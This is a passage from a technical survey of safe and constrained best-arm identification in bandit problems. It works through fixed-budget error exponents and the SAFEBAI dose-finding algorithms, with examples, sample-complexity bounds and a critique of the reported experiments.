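The limit can also apply to an arm's variance instead of its average cost. Hou and colleagues (2023) developed an almost optimal algorithm for finding the best arm under such a limit, also in the fixed-confidence setting. It would suit an investor who wants the highest average return among assets that don't fluctuate too much.

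### When the number of tests is fixed

In the fixed-budget setting, the learner has $N$ tests and must make its answer as reliable as it can. *Pure Exploration for Constrained Best Mixed Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget* (Tang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies mixtures in this setting and places no constraint on exploration. The ideal shares depend on unknown costs and no finite number of tests reveals them exactly, so the aim is only to find which arms have a non-zero share. By the theory of linear programming, $L$ cost limits require at most $L+1$ arms. At each step, the algorithm scores each remaining arm by the best reward of any basic solution (a feasible combination of at most $L+1$ arms) that includes it, then drops the arm with the lowest score. It treats a constraint that turns out not to bind as an extra, imaginary arm. Tang and colleagues proved that the probability of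 error falls exponentially with the budget.

For single arms with linear rewards and costs, Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, found the exact rate at which the error probability falls. To leading order it is $e^{-\Gamma T}$ after $T$ tests, where the exponent $\Gamma$ depends on the problem. Let $w$ be the division of tests and $A(w)$ the design matrix as before, let $D(z)$ be the optimality gap, and let both kinds of noise have standard deviation 1. Then

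$$\Gamma = \max_{w}\ \min_{z}\ f(w,z),$$

and $f$ depends on the kind of mistake that $z$ could cause:

| Arm $z$ | Mistake to avoid | $f(w,z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible, with a higher reward than the best feasible arm | Taking it for feasible | $\dfrac{S(z)^2}{2\|z\|^2_{A(w)^{-1}}}$ |
| Feasible, with a lower reward | Taking it for the better arm | $\dfrac{D(z)^2}{2\|z-z_*\|^2_{A(w)^{-1}}}$ |
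| Infeasible, with a lower reward | Both at once | The sum of the two expressions above |
| The best feasible arm $z_*$ | Taking it for infeasible | $\dfrac{S(z_*)^2}{2\|z_*\|^2_{A(w)^{-1}}}$ |

The entry for arms that are both infeasible and worse is a sum because the learner would have to be wrong about both the cost and the reward. BESIDE exploits the same trade-off. For the three arms A, B and C, the best division of tests is 40%, 20% and 40%, and $\Gamma$ is about 0.025. An error probability of 5% then requires about 120 tests, in the same proportions as the earlier count of 48, 24 and 48. If the learner had to determine whether C is safe instead of comparing its reward with A's, $\Gamma$ would drop to about 0.0002 and the number of tests would rise to about 15,000.

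Bian and Tan proved that their algorithm achieves this exponent and that no way of choosing tests achieves a larger one. Both results concern the posterior probability of error, which is the Bayesian probability, given the data, that the answer is wrong. This differs from the share of wrong answers over many repetitions of the experiment. Both results hold only as $T$ grows without limit, so the figure of 120 tests is only a guide.

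The algorithm, BLFAIPS, also plays a game against itself. At each step it finds the arm that currently looks like the best feasible one, then draws from the posterior distribution a random pair of reward and cost vectors for which that arm would be the wrong answer. It then shifts its testing towards the arms whose readings would best distinguish the drawn vectors from the current estimates. To learn something about everything, it uses a share $t^{-1/4}$ of its tests on a general-purpose design, which is still about 15% at step 2,000. The learning rate adjusts itself, so the user doesn't have to tune it.

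In simulations, BLFAIPS identified the best feasible arm more reliably than its practical competitors, including a version of Thompson sampling that always tests the arm that currently looks best. It also did better at picking, from 20 films in the MovieLens data, the highest-rated one with an IMDb rating below 7.5.

One of the simulated problems shows how much testing infeasible arms can help. An arm's reward is its first coordinate, and the arm is feasible if its second coordinate is at most 0.5. The best feasible arm is $(1, 0)$, and its closest rival is roughly $(0.995, 0.1)$. The rival would be better if the second coordinate contributed even slightly to the reward, so the learner has to measure that contribution precisely. The arm $(0,1)$ measures it directly but is infeasible, since its second coordinate is twice the limit. The best feasible arm for measuring it is $(0, 0.15)$, which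 needs about 44 times as many tests to reach the same precision because its signal is weaker.

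## Choosing the best drug when doses must stay safe: linear responses

In a trial on patients, every test has to be safe, so the learner can't try an infeasible arm to improve its estimates. It has to start with doses so low that their effects barely show above the noise. Higher doses would be more informative, but the safe limit is unknown. Wang and colleagues study this problem in two models. In the first, effect and toxicity are both proportional to the dose. This model is simple enough to work out how the number of tests must grow as the drugs become harder to tell apart.

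There are $d$ drugs. In each test the learner picks a drug $i$ and a dose $a$, and observes

$$y = a\theta_i + \eta, \qquad z = a\mu_i + w,$$

where $y$ is the effect, $z$ is the toxicity, and $\eta$ and $w$ are random errors. The slopes $\theta_i$ and $\mu_i$ are unknown, and neither is negative. As before, a dose is safe if $a\mu_i$ is at most the known limit $\gamma$. For each drug the learner also knows a safe starting dose $a_{0,i}$ and a maximum dose $M_i$ that it can't exceed in any case.

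Unless the maximum dose is lower, the largest safe dose of drug $i$ is $\gamma/\mu_i$, and its effect at that dose is $\gamma\theta_i/\mu_i$. This effect is proportional to the ratio $\rho_i = \theta_i/\mu_i$, the effect per unit of toxicity. A drug that is twice as potent per milligram as another but four times as toxic has half the safe effect. The learner has to name the drug with the largest safe effect but not its largest safe dose, which it can find afterwards by testing that drug further. The optimality gap $\Delta_i$ is the largest safe effect of the best drug minus that of drug $i$.

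The algorithm must be δ-PAC safe, which here means giving only safe doses and naming the best drug, each with probability at least $1-\delta$. Wang and colleagues point out that in earlier bandit research on dose-finding, the learner looked for the largest safe dose of a single drug and could test any dose without penalty.

### The fewest tests that can be enough

For the lower bound, Wang and colleagues assume that there is no maximum dose and that both readings carry independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation 1. Write $\rho_*$ for the ratio of the best drug. The expected number of tests $\tau$ then satisfies

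$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \ \ge\ \frac{2}{3}\,\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\ \sum_{i \ne *} \frac{1 + \rho_*^2 + \rho_i^2}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

The 1 in the numerator gives the familiar sum of $1/\Delta_i^2$, which accounts for the tests any learner needs to show that the other drugs are worse. The two squared ratios account for the tests needed to find each drug's limit. To see why a ratio appears, suppose the learner tests drug $i$ at its largest safe dose $n$ times, with an average effect reading $Y$ and an average toxicity reading $Z$. Its estimate of the largest safe effect is $\gamma Y/Z$. The noise in $Y$ shifts this estimate by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the noise in $Z$ shifts it by about $\rho_i/\sqrt{n}$. If the toxicity reading is 1% too low, the learner overestimates the largest safe dose by about 1%, and a 1% error is larger in absolute terms for a drug with a large safe effect.

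The proof changes the slopes of each inferior drug until it would be the best one. A learner that is rarely wrong has to collect enough evidence to tell the true drug from each altered version. For a version with a greater effect, this takes about $2/\Delta_i^2$ tests at the largest safe dose, multiplied by the logarithm. For a version with lower toxicity, which patients could take at higher doses, the number is $2\rho_*^2/\Delta_i^2$. A third version lowers the toxicity even further and contributes $2\rho_i^2/\Delta_i^2$, which is always less than the second number. The learner needs at least the largest of the three numbers. Wang and colleagues replace the largest number with the average of all three, which explains the factor of two thirds.

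Their experiments use an instance that shows how large these terms are. The limit is $\gamma = 1$, and the ten drugs have the following slopes.

| Drug | Effect slope $\theta$ | Toxicity slope $\mu$ | Largest safe dose | Largest safe effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 to 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Drug 2 contributes $(1 + 1 + 0.36)/0.16 = 14.75$ to the sum in the lower bound, and each of the last eight drugs contributes $(1 + 1 + 0.04)/0.64 = 3.19$. The total is about 40, compared with about 19 for the plain sum of $1/\Delta_i^2$. These figures are for noise of variance 1. The experiments used a variance of 0.5, which halves the number of tests.

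The theorem alone doesn't prove that not knowing the limits doubles the number of tests needed. At $\delta = 0.05$ it gives a minimum of 57 tests, while the first altered version, in which only the effect changes, already gives a minimum of $2 \times 18.75 \times 2.12$, or about 80. So in this instance, averaging lowers the minimum by more than the toxicity terms raise it.

A version of the drug with both slopes changed restores the conclusion. At its largest safe dose, drug $i$ has an average effect of $\gamma\rho_i$ and an average toxicity of $\gamma$, which is a point in the plane. The drug would tie with the best one if this point lay on the line where effect equals $\rho_*$ times toxicity, and its distance from that line is $\Delta_i/\sqrt{1+\rho_*^2}$. The nearest point on the line is the version that is hardest to tell from the truth. Ruling it out takes at least

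$$\frac{2\,(1+\rho_*^2)}{\Delta_i^2}\,\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

tests of drug $i$. For the ten drugs this adds up to about 160 tests, twice the 80 that would be the minimum if the learner knew every limit.

In the theorem, the learner may give any safe dose from the first test on without having to certify that it is safe, which no real learner could do. The lower bound still holds, so it can't be caused by the need to raise doses slowly and carefully. The learner isn't told, however, that the permitted doses are exactly the safe ones. If it knew that, it could divide $\gamma$ by the largest permitted dose of each drug to get that drug's toxicity slope, and only the plain sum of $1/\Delta_i^2$ would remain.

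### Raising the dose in rounds

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues, SAFEBAI-LINEAR, works in rounds $\ell = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ with a tolerance $\epsilon = 2^{-\ell}$ that halves each time. In every round it tests each remaining drug at the largest dose $a$ that it has certified so far, which in the first round is the starting dose. The number of tests per drug is

$$N_\ell = \left\lceil \frac{2\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8d\ell^2}{\delta} \right\rceil,$$

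which is enough to bring both average readings within $\epsilon$ of their true values with high probability. Dividing the averages by the dose gives estimates $\hat\theta_i$ and $\hat\mu_i$ of the slopes, each with an error of at most $\epsilon/a$.

The toxicity estimate limits the largest safe dose on both sides:

$$\frac{\gamma}{\hat\mu_i + \epsilon/a} \ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{\mu_i}\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{\hat\mu_i - \epsilon/a}.$$

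The left side becomes the dose for the next round, unless it is below the starting dose or above the maximum. The right side is a dose beyond which the drug is certainly unsafe. In early rounds the right side's denominator may be zero or negative. The data then put no upper limit on the safe dose, so the learner has to keep $M_i$ as its upper limit. The published pseudocode omits this case.

That each new dose is safe takes two lines to prove. If the estimate is within its margin of error, then $\mu_i \le \hat\mu_i + \epsilon/a$. The average toxicity at the new dose is therefore

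$$\frac{\gamma\,\mu_i}{\hat\mu_i + \epsilon/a} \ \le\ \gamma.$$

The learner runs enough tests in each round that the total chance of any estimate missing its margin, over all drugs and all rounds, is at most $\delta$. If every estimate stays within its margin, all doses are safe and the answer is correct, so both hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The algorithm ends each round by eliminating drugs. The largest safe effect of a drug is at most the upper limit on its dose times $(\hat\theta_i + \epsilon/a)$, and at least the newly certified dose times $(\hat\theta_i - \epsilon/a)$. The algorithm drops every drug whose upper bound is below another drug's lower bound, and it stops when one drug is left.

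As an example, suppose each of the ten drugs above has a starting dose of 0.1 and a maximum of 1.5, as in the experiments. The noise has variance 1, and $\delta = 0.05$. If every average equaled its true value, the rounds would go as follows.

| Round | Tests of each remaining drug | Dose of drug 1 | Dose of drug 2 | Dose of drugs 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 281 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
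| 3 | 1,226 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 5,197 | 0.76 | 0.53 | dropped |

After the third round, the learner's bounds put drug 1's safe effect at 0.52 or more and those of drugs 3 to 10 at 0.48 or less. It drops those eight drugs, although it has never given any of them at more than two thirds of its largest safe dose. After the fourth round, the bounds are at least 0.85 for drug 1 and at most 0.74 for drug 2, so the learner stops. By then it has also certified a dose of 0.92 for drug 1, which is 8% below the true limit.

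The total is about 26,000 tests. In a real run the estimates would vary, and because the margin in the third round is small, some of the weak drugs would often survive into the fourth, where each would need over 5,000 tests. No clinical trial of this kind could recruit so many patients, but the example assumes noise as large as the toxicity limit, which is pessimistic. If the standard deviation were a tenth of the limit, the same four rounds would take fewer than 300 tests.

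### How near the algorithm comes to the lower bound

Suppose that every maximum dose $M_i$ is unsafe, so that toxicity always sets the limit. Corollary 1 of Wang and colleagues then guarantees that SAFEBAI-LINEAR, with probability at least $1-\delta$, gives only safe doses, names the best drug, and needs at most of order

$$\log\frac{d}{\delta}\ \left(\ \sum_{i \ne *} \frac{1 + \rho_*^2 + \rho_i^2}{\Delta_i^2} \ +\ \sum_{i\neq *} \max\left\{\frac{1}{\gamma^8},\ s_i,\ s_*\right\}\right)$$

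tests, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors. The first sum is the one in the lower bound. The second doesn't depend on the gaps. It covers the cost of working up from the starting dose, which enters through

$$s_i = C_\gamma \cdot 2^{\,4\sqrt{\log_2 (1/(a_{0,i}\mu_i))}},$$

where $C_\gamma$ depends only on $\gamma$ (and the quantity inside the logarithm counts as at least 2).

This term grows more slowly than any power of $1/(a_{0,i}\mu_i)$, so the number of tests rises only slowly as the starting dose is lowered. While the dose is far below the limit, the new dose $\gamma/(\hat\mu_i + \epsilon/a)$ is roughly $2^\ell\gamma$ times the old one. With $\gamma = 1$, the dose can double in the first round, quadruple in the second and grow eightfold in the third. Again with exact averages, drug 1 would reach 92% of its limit after four rounds from a starting dose of 0.1, and 94% after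 five rounds from a starting dose of 0.001. Starting a hundred times lower therefore adds only one round, though the last round always takes the most tests, about four times as many as the one before.

If the toxicity limit $\gamma$ is a tenth of the noise, the term $1/\gamma^8$ is a hundred million. A small limit is bound to cause some delay, because toxicity readings at safe doses average at most $\gamma$ and provide little information until the tolerance $\epsilon$ has fallen below that level. But this should add only about $1/\gamma^2$ tests. The higher power seems to come from the proof, which tracks a lower bound on the dose from round to round and lets it fall below the starting dose in early rounds, even though the algorithm never uses a dose that low.

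Even when $\gamma$ is 1, the guarantee is much weaker than the order notation suggests. The appendix of Wang and colleagues contains a version with explicit constants, and for the ten drugs, at unit variance and $\delta = 0.05$, it comes to about 54 million tests. The calculation with exact averages needed 26,000, and the lower bound is in the low hundreds at most. The bound is so large because the proof doesn't guarantee that any drug is eliminated before the eighth round, however large its gap, and this introduces a factor of $2^{16}$. With $\gamma = 1$ and ratios near 1, the gaps affect the bound only when they are below about 0.06. The match between the upper and lower bounds therefore describes how the number of tests grows as the gaps shrink, but is little help in deciding how many patients to recruit for a trial.

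The main theorem also covers drugs whose maximum dose is safe, for instance because a tablet can't hold more. The learner then doesn't have to locate the toxicity limit of such a drug, but it may have to certify the maximum dose. This adds a term

$$\frac{(M_i\mu_i/\gamma)^2}{(\gamma - M_i\mu_i)^2},$$

which grows with the inverse square of the safety gap at that dose. With $\gamma = 1$ and a maximum dose whose toxicity is 0.99, the term is about 9,800. The learner can often avoid most of this cost, because it may be able to eliminate the drug before it has found out whether the maximum is safe. Wang and colleagues prove that such early exits are possible, and leave them out of the theorem to keep it readable.

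### Experiments against SafeOpt and Safe-LTS

In experiments first reported in 2021, Wang and colleagues ran their algorithm on 5, 10 and 20 drugs with the slopes given above, averaging ten trials for each number of drugs. They compared it with two earlier algorithms, SafeOpt and Safe-LTS. SafeOpt expands outward from a known safe option. Safe-LTS, by Moradipari and colleagues, draws plausible slopes at random, treats them as true, and tries to earn as much reward as possible within the safety limit.

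All three algorithms identified the best drug in every trial, and none gave an unsafe dose. The number of tests grew in proportion to the number of drugs, and SAFEBAI-LINEAR needed clearly fewer than the other two. With ten drugs, Wang and colleagues also tracked the gap between the best possible safe effect and the effect of the currently favoured drug at its largest certified dose. This gap shrank fastest under SAFEBAI-LINEAR, so its provisional answers were also better.

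They attribute the difference to the tests that the other two algorithms use to find the largest safe dose of drugs that can't be the best. In the example above, SAFEBAI-LINEAR stops testing drugs 3 to 10 while their doses are still well below the limit.

Neither rival was designed for this task. Safe-LTS was designed to earn reward while learning, and SafeOpt to find the best single option rather than the best of several drugs, so Wang and colleagues had to add stopping rules to both. For SafeOpt, they divided each drug's range into 50 doses and let it stop only when it had found all the safe doses that might be optimal and one drug was clearly ahead. This rule causes much of the extra work for which SafeOpt is then criticised. However, they also helped SafeOpt by using confidence intervals that account for the drugs being unrelated, which makes the intervals narrower when there are many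 drugs. The instance favours elimination, since with 20 drugs, 18 of the 19 inferior ones have a gap of 0.8. If all the drugs were nearly as good as the best, the learner would have to bring each of them close to its limit, and dropping drugs early would save less.

In 2023, Shang and colleagues extended the linear model to a more general linear version. They found that safety adds a separate term to the sample complexity because the learner must begin with a phase of exploration.

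### Safe compared with what?

How much safety costs depends on the learner that serves as the comparison, because tests at higher doses give more information. For telling a toxicity slope $\mu$ from another slope $\mu'$, the information in one test at dose $a$ is

$$\frac{a^2(\mu-\mu')^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

and the same holds for the effect. One test at twice the dose is worth four tests at the original dose. This square appears in the proof of the lower bound, where the required number of tests of drug $i$ is proportional to $1/a^2$. Wang and colleagues obtain their theorem by inserting the largest safe dose, which makes the bound as small as safety allows.

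A learner that ignores safety and has no maximum dose could test at twenty times the largest safe doses. Each test would then give as much information as 400 safe ones, and the figure of 160 tests for the ten drugs would fall to 0.4. A single test of each drug would practically be enough to find the best one. The ratio of the tests a safe learner needs to the tests this learner needs grows without limit as this learner's doses rise, so it is useless as a standard for measuring how much safety slows learning.

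Other comparisons give finite answers. The next table shows the sum from the lower bound for the ten drugs. This sum measures difficulty, and multiplying it by constants and a logarithm gives a number of tests.

| Learner | Sum |
|---|---|
| May give any dose, with no maximum | close to 0 |
| May give any dose up to 1.5, safe or not | 3.4 |
| Gives only safe doses and knows every drug's limit | 19 |
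| Gives only safe doses and has to find the limits | 40 |
| Never exceeds the starting dose of 0.1 | 760 |

Safety makes the problem about twelve times as hard as it is for a reckless learner with a maximum dose of 1.5, and about twice as hard as it is for a learner who knows the limits. Wang and colleagues chose to compare against a learner that may give any safe dose but has to find the limits. The added difficulty is then only a matter of constants, logarithms and the extra measurements needed to work up from the starting dose. This comparison isolates what certifying each dose adds, which is the part that a better algorithm could reduce. A hospital that wants to know how much longer safety makes a trial would need the comparison with the reckless learner instead, and the answer would depend mostly on that learner's maximum dose. The last row shows how much the algorithm gains by raising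 its doses at all.

All this assumes that the noise stays the same as the dose goes up. That is reasonable if the noise comes from the measuring instrument, but less so if it comes from differences between patients, which a strong dose may amplify. In the model of *Safety by Design*, the dose multiplies both the average and the noise. Dividing a reading by the known dose response then gives the slope plus noise whose size doesn't depend on the dose, so a tiny dose is as informative as a large one. Under this model the learner would have no reason to raise the dose to learn, and every row of the table would have the same sum except the row for the learner who knows the limits.

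Variation between patients also affects what "safe" means. Wang and colleagues limit the average toxicity. At the largest dose they allow, this average is exactly at the limit, and with symmetrical noise half of all readings exceed it. That does no harm if the noise is measurement error, but if it reflects real differences, half the patients suffer more toxicity than the limit permits. *Safety by Design* therefore limits the toxicity that actually occurs in each round. If $c$ is the average toxicity at full dose and $\kappa$ bounds the size of the noise there, a dose with relative strength $g$ is acceptable when

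$$g\left(c + \kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $\delta$ is now the tolerated chance that a patient exceeds it. With $c = \tau = 1$, $\kappa = 0.2$ and a tolerance of 5%, the strongest acceptable dose has two thirds of the full strength, whereas a limit on the average would allow all of it.

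## When responses are only known to rise with the dose

SAFEBAI-LINEAR can work out a drug's whole response from tests at one low dose, because it assumes that effect and toxicity are proportional to the dose. Few real drugs behave so simply. In their second model, Wang and colleagues assume only that a higher dose never has a smaller effect and is always more toxic. A test of drug $i$ at dose $a$ returns

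$$y = f_i(a) + \eta, \qquad z = g_i(a) + w,$$

where the shapes of the effect curve $f_i$ and the toxicity curve $g_i$ are unknown. The effect lies between 0 and 1. Toxicity rises by at most 1 per unit of dose, which is a Lipschitz constant of 1. (If the known constant is different, a change in the unit of dose makes it 1.) The learner again has a safe starting dose $a_{0,i}$ for each drug and a known limit $\gamma$.

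Let $g_i^{-1}(x)$ be the dose at which the toxicity of drug $i$ reaches $x$. The largest safe dose of drug $i$ is then $g_i^{-1}(\gamma)$, and the learner has to name the drug with the largest effect at its own largest safe dose. The optimality gap $\Delta_i$ has the same meaning as before.

### Why safe doses can't rule out a drug

Suppose drug A has an effect of 0.6 at a certified dose. The learner has tested drug B at many doses, up to just below B's limit, and the effect was 0.3 every time. B's effect may stay at 0.3 up to the limit, or it may jump to 0.9 in the small untested interval. Both curves fit the readings, so the learner can't drop B.

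When the effect rises with the dose, measuring it at one dose gives an upper bound only on the effect of that dose or lower ones. To get an upper bound on B's largest safe effect, the learner must therefore test B at its largest safe dose or higher. It can't aim for exactly that dose, because noisy readings never prove that a dose is at the safety limit rather than slightly above it.

Knowing how fast the effect can rise doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the toxicity curve may be almost flat near the limit. If the limit is 0.3 and a dose has a toxicity of 0.29, the largest safe dose could be 0.01 units higher or 10 units higher. In the second case, the effect could be much larger at the largest safe dose.

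Wang and colleagues therefore introduce an allowance $\epsilon_{\text{safe}} > 0$. The learner may give any dose with

$$g_i(a) \le \gamma + \epsilon_{\text{safe}},$$

but it still compares the drugs by their effects at toxicity $\gamma$.

With this allowance, their algorithm no longer meets their definition of δ-safe, which requires every test to stay within $\gamma$. The algorithm drops a drug only after testing it past the limit, and it stops only when one drug is left, so every completed run has tested all the other drugs past the limit. In their 2021 preprint, Wang and colleagues stated that the algorithm "will only pull safe arms during execution". The main theorem in the published 2022 version guarantees only that toxicity stays within $\gamma + \epsilon_{\text{safe}}$, although the abstract still describes the algorithm as guaranteed to learn safely.

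As with BESIDE, a user who can't accept any excess can lower the limit by the allowance, but the learner then compares the drugs at the lower limit. If the true limit is 0.3 and the allowance is 0.05, the learner may reject a drug whose effect climbs steeply between toxicities of 0.25 and 0.3 in favor of one that is worse at 0.3.

In medicine, a small excess is often acceptable. Chen and colleagues note that the usual bandit version of dose-finding looks for the dose whose toxicity is closest to the threshold, so being slightly over counts no worse than being slightly under. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (2026) targets the highest dose at which the probability of reaching the toxicity threshold remains acceptable. For the pump, allowing a small excess would make sense only if the vibration limit already included a margin.

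### Up to the limit, past it and back

The algorithm, SAFEBAI-MONOTONIC, works in rounds and halves the tolerance $\epsilon$ each round, like SAFEBAI-LINEAR. For each remaining drug it keeps a lower dose, which approaches the limit from below, and an upper dose, which crosses the limit and then comes back towards it. Both begin at the starting dose. Each time the algorithm tries a dose, it runs a batch of tests. The batch size follows the same formula as in SAFEBAI-LINEAR, except that the logarithm is $\log(8t^2/\delta)$, where $t$ counts the batches so far. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average effect $\hat f_i$ and the average toxicity $\hat g_i$ are within $\epsilon$ of their true values in every batch.

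The lower dose rises by the estimated distance to the limit, minus the tolerance:

$$a' = a + \gamma - \hat g_i(a) - \epsilon.$$

The new dose is safe because toxicity rises by at most 1 per unit of dose and $\hat g_i(a) + \epsilon$ is at least $g_i(a)$:

$$g_i(a') \le g_i(a) + \gamma - \hat g_i(a) - \epsilon \le \gamma.$$

The algorithm keeps stepping at the same tolerance while the estimated distance to the limit is more than $2\epsilon$. Each step is then longer than $\epsilon$, and more precise readings would lengthen it only a little. Once the distance falls to $2\epsilon$ or less, subtracting $\epsilon$ would remove at least half of the step, so it becomes worthwhile to halve the tolerance, even though this requires batches four times as large.

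Suppose that toxicity is half the dose, the limit is 1, the starting dose is 0, and every average is exact. With a tolerance of $\tfrac14$, the learner moves to 0.75 and then to 1.125, where toxicity is about 0.44 below the limit. It then halves the tolerance, moves to 1.44 and 1.59, and continues in this way towards the largest safe dose, which is 2.

The upper dose rises by the same rule with $\gamma + \epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ in place of $\gamma$, and by the same proof its toxicity never exceeds this higher limit. After each step the algorithm checks whether $\hat g_i - \epsilon \ge \gamma$. If so, the dose's toxicity has reached the true limit, and its effect is an upper bound on the drug's largest safe effect. The check passes no later than the first round whose tolerance is $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}/8$ or less.

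The ceiling may be too high, since the effect can keep rising beyond the limit. From the next round on, the algorithm therefore lowers the upper dose by binary search. It first tries the midpoint between the lower and upper doses. If the readings show that the midpoint is past the limit, the midpoint becomes the new upper dose. Otherwise the algorithm moves halfway towards the old upper dose and tries again. If it gets within $\epsilon$ of the old upper dose without finding a new one, it keeps the old one for the round.

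At the end of each round, the algorithm drops drug $i$ if its upper dose $u_i$ has crossed the limit and

$$\hat f_i(u_i) + 2\epsilon \ \le\ \max_j \hat f_j(s_j),$$

where $s_j$ is the lower dose of drug $j$. The $2\epsilon$ covers the errors in both averages. Some other drug then has a safe dose that is at least as effective as anything drug $i$ can safely achieve.

Wang and colleagues also assume that each drug's toxicity reaches every level between $\gamma$ and $\gamma + \epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ at some dose. The algorithm as written depends on this assumption, though they describe it as mainly technical. If a drug's toxicity levelled off below the limit, its upper dose would never cross it, and the algorithm could never drop the drug.

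### What the allowance costs

For a readable bound on the number of tests, Wang and colleagues assume that toxicity rises by at least $1/L$ per unit of dose, from the dose at which it is 1.5 below the limit to the dose at which it is $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ above. The learner doesn't need to know $L$. Their Corollary 2 then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm names the best drug, keeps toxicity within $\gamma+\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ and needs at most of order

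$$\log\frac1\delta \sum_{i\neq *} \frac{(1+L)\left(b_i/\epsilon_{\text{safe}}\right)^2 + L^3 + 1}{\Delta_i^2} \ +\ \sum_i r_i$$

tests, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $b_i$ is the largest safe dose of drug $i$. The term $r_i$ adds up two distances, from the starting dose to the dose at which toxicity is $\tfrac12$ below $\gamma$, and from the starting dose to the dose at which it is $\tfrac12$ below $\gamma + \epsilon_{\text{safe}}$. The proof also uses a limit of 1 on the slope of the effect curves, which the published assumptions omit. Unlike in the linear model, there is no lower bound to show how much of this cost is unavoidable.

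The parameter $L$ is large if the toxicity curve is nearly flat somewhere in this range. A flat curve increases the number of tests needed for two reasons. First, the algorithm has to allow for the steepest possible curve, so its steps are short compared with the distance it must cover, and it may need up to about $5L$ steps per round for each of the two doses. Second, a small error in toxicity leaves a large uncertainty about the largest safe dose, and therefore about the effect at that dose. This uncertainty contributes a factor of $L^2$.

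The algorithm covers the distances in the last sum in steps of at least $\tfrac12$. It uses the coarsest tolerance for these steps, so each batch is small. But the number of steps grows in proportion to the distance, whereas in the linear model the dose could grow by a multiplicative factor each round.

The term with $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ contains the largest safe dose itself, so its value depends on where the dose scale's zero is set. The algorithm's actual performance can't depend on this choice, because moving the zero doesn't change any of the algorithm's steps. Measuring each drug's doses from its starting dose removes the ambiguity and makes $b_i$ the distance from the starting dose to the largest safe dose.

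The next table shows the effect of halving the allowance. The second column gives the numerator of the fraction in Corollary 2 for $L=1$ and a distance of 1. The third gives the number of tests needed to prove, with 95% confidence, that a dose at the top of the allowance is over the limit. This number comes from the first section's formula, $(2\sigma^2/G^2)\log(1/\delta)$, with $G=\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ and a noise variance of 0.1.

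| Allowance $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ | Numerator in Corollary 2 | Tests past the limit, per drug | Their total excess toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 202 | 60 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 802 | 240 | 12 |

Halving the allowance makes the bound about four times as large. Each patient's excess toxicity halves, but four times as many patients receive an excessive dose, so the total excess doubles. A very small allowance is therefore not obviously more ethical. It makes sense if harm grows much faster than the excess, as it would if patients could tolerate an excess of 0.05 but not one of 0.1.

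Corollary 2 probably overstates the number of samples needed for drugs with small gaps, because it multiplies $1/\epsilon_{\text{safe}}^2$ by $1/\Delta_i^2$. Once the upper dose has crossed the limit, it is at most $L\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ above the largest safe dose, so the binary search starts close to its target. The proof uses the whole distance from zero. With the shorter distance, the samples needed to cross the limit would become a separate term of order $L/\epsilon_{\text{safe}}^2$, added to about $(1+L^3)/\Delta_i^2$. For $L=1$ and a gap of 0.01, reducing the allowance from 0.1 to 0.05 would then add about 300 samples to a total of about 20,000, again ignoring constants, instead of quadrupling the total.

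### The drug simulation

Wang and colleagues compared the algorithm with SafeOpt on simulated sets of 3, 5, 10 and 20 drugs. Effect and toxicity followed logistic curves,

$$f_i(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_i a}}, \qquad g_i(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

with $\theta_1 = 0.01$ for the best drug and $\theta_i = 10$ for the others. The toxicity limit was 0.3 and the noise had variance 0.1. Averaged over 20 trials, SAFEBAI-MONOTONIC needed roughly half as many tests as SafeOpt for every number of drugs, and both algorithms always found the best one.

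The doses in this simulation are negative. They start at −3, toxicity reaches the limit at about −0.85, and the maximum is −0.5. If these were actual doses, a dose of zero would have a toxicity of 0.5, so giving no drug at all would be unsafe. They make more sense as logarithms of doses, in which case the starting dose is 0.05 and the largest safe dose is 0.43.

At the limit, the best drug has an effect of 0.498 and the others have almost none, a gap of about 0.497. If the learner knew the largest safe doses, about ten tests would be enough to tell the best drug from any one of the others. Nearly all the effort therefore goes into finding and crossing the limits. The best drug's effect is already 0.49 at the starting dose, while the effect of the others reaches 0.5 at a dose of zero, not far beyond the limit. An algorithm that assumes only that effects rise with the dose has to check that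 this increase doesn't happen at a lower dose.

The factor of two is not a clear-cut comparison with SafeOpt. SafeOpt tests only doses that it has certified as safe, while SAFEBAI-MONOTONIC may use its allowance. Wang and colleagues report that no algorithm tested an unsafe dose. But under its elimination rule, SAFEBAI-MONOTONIC must have given doses with a toxicity above 0.3, so that can be true only if doses within the allowance count as safe. Wang and colleagues also simplified both algorithms, using a fixed width for SafeOpt's confidence intervals and a smaller batch size for their own. Corollary 2 doesn't cover these drugs, because it requires toxicity levels down to −1.2 and a logistic curve never falls below zero.

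Wang and colleagues add that SafeOpt becomes slow to run beyond 5,000 tests. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) adapts the logistic toxicity model so that toxicity rises with the patient's age as well as the dose, and looks for the largest safe dose at every age. Its algorithm, M-SafeUCB, found the safe region about as well as SafeOpt, which could take more than ten times as much computation. M-SafeUCB doesn't need to exceed the limit, because it only has to find safe doses, not prove that one drug is worse than another.

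### Ruling out a drug without exceeding the limit

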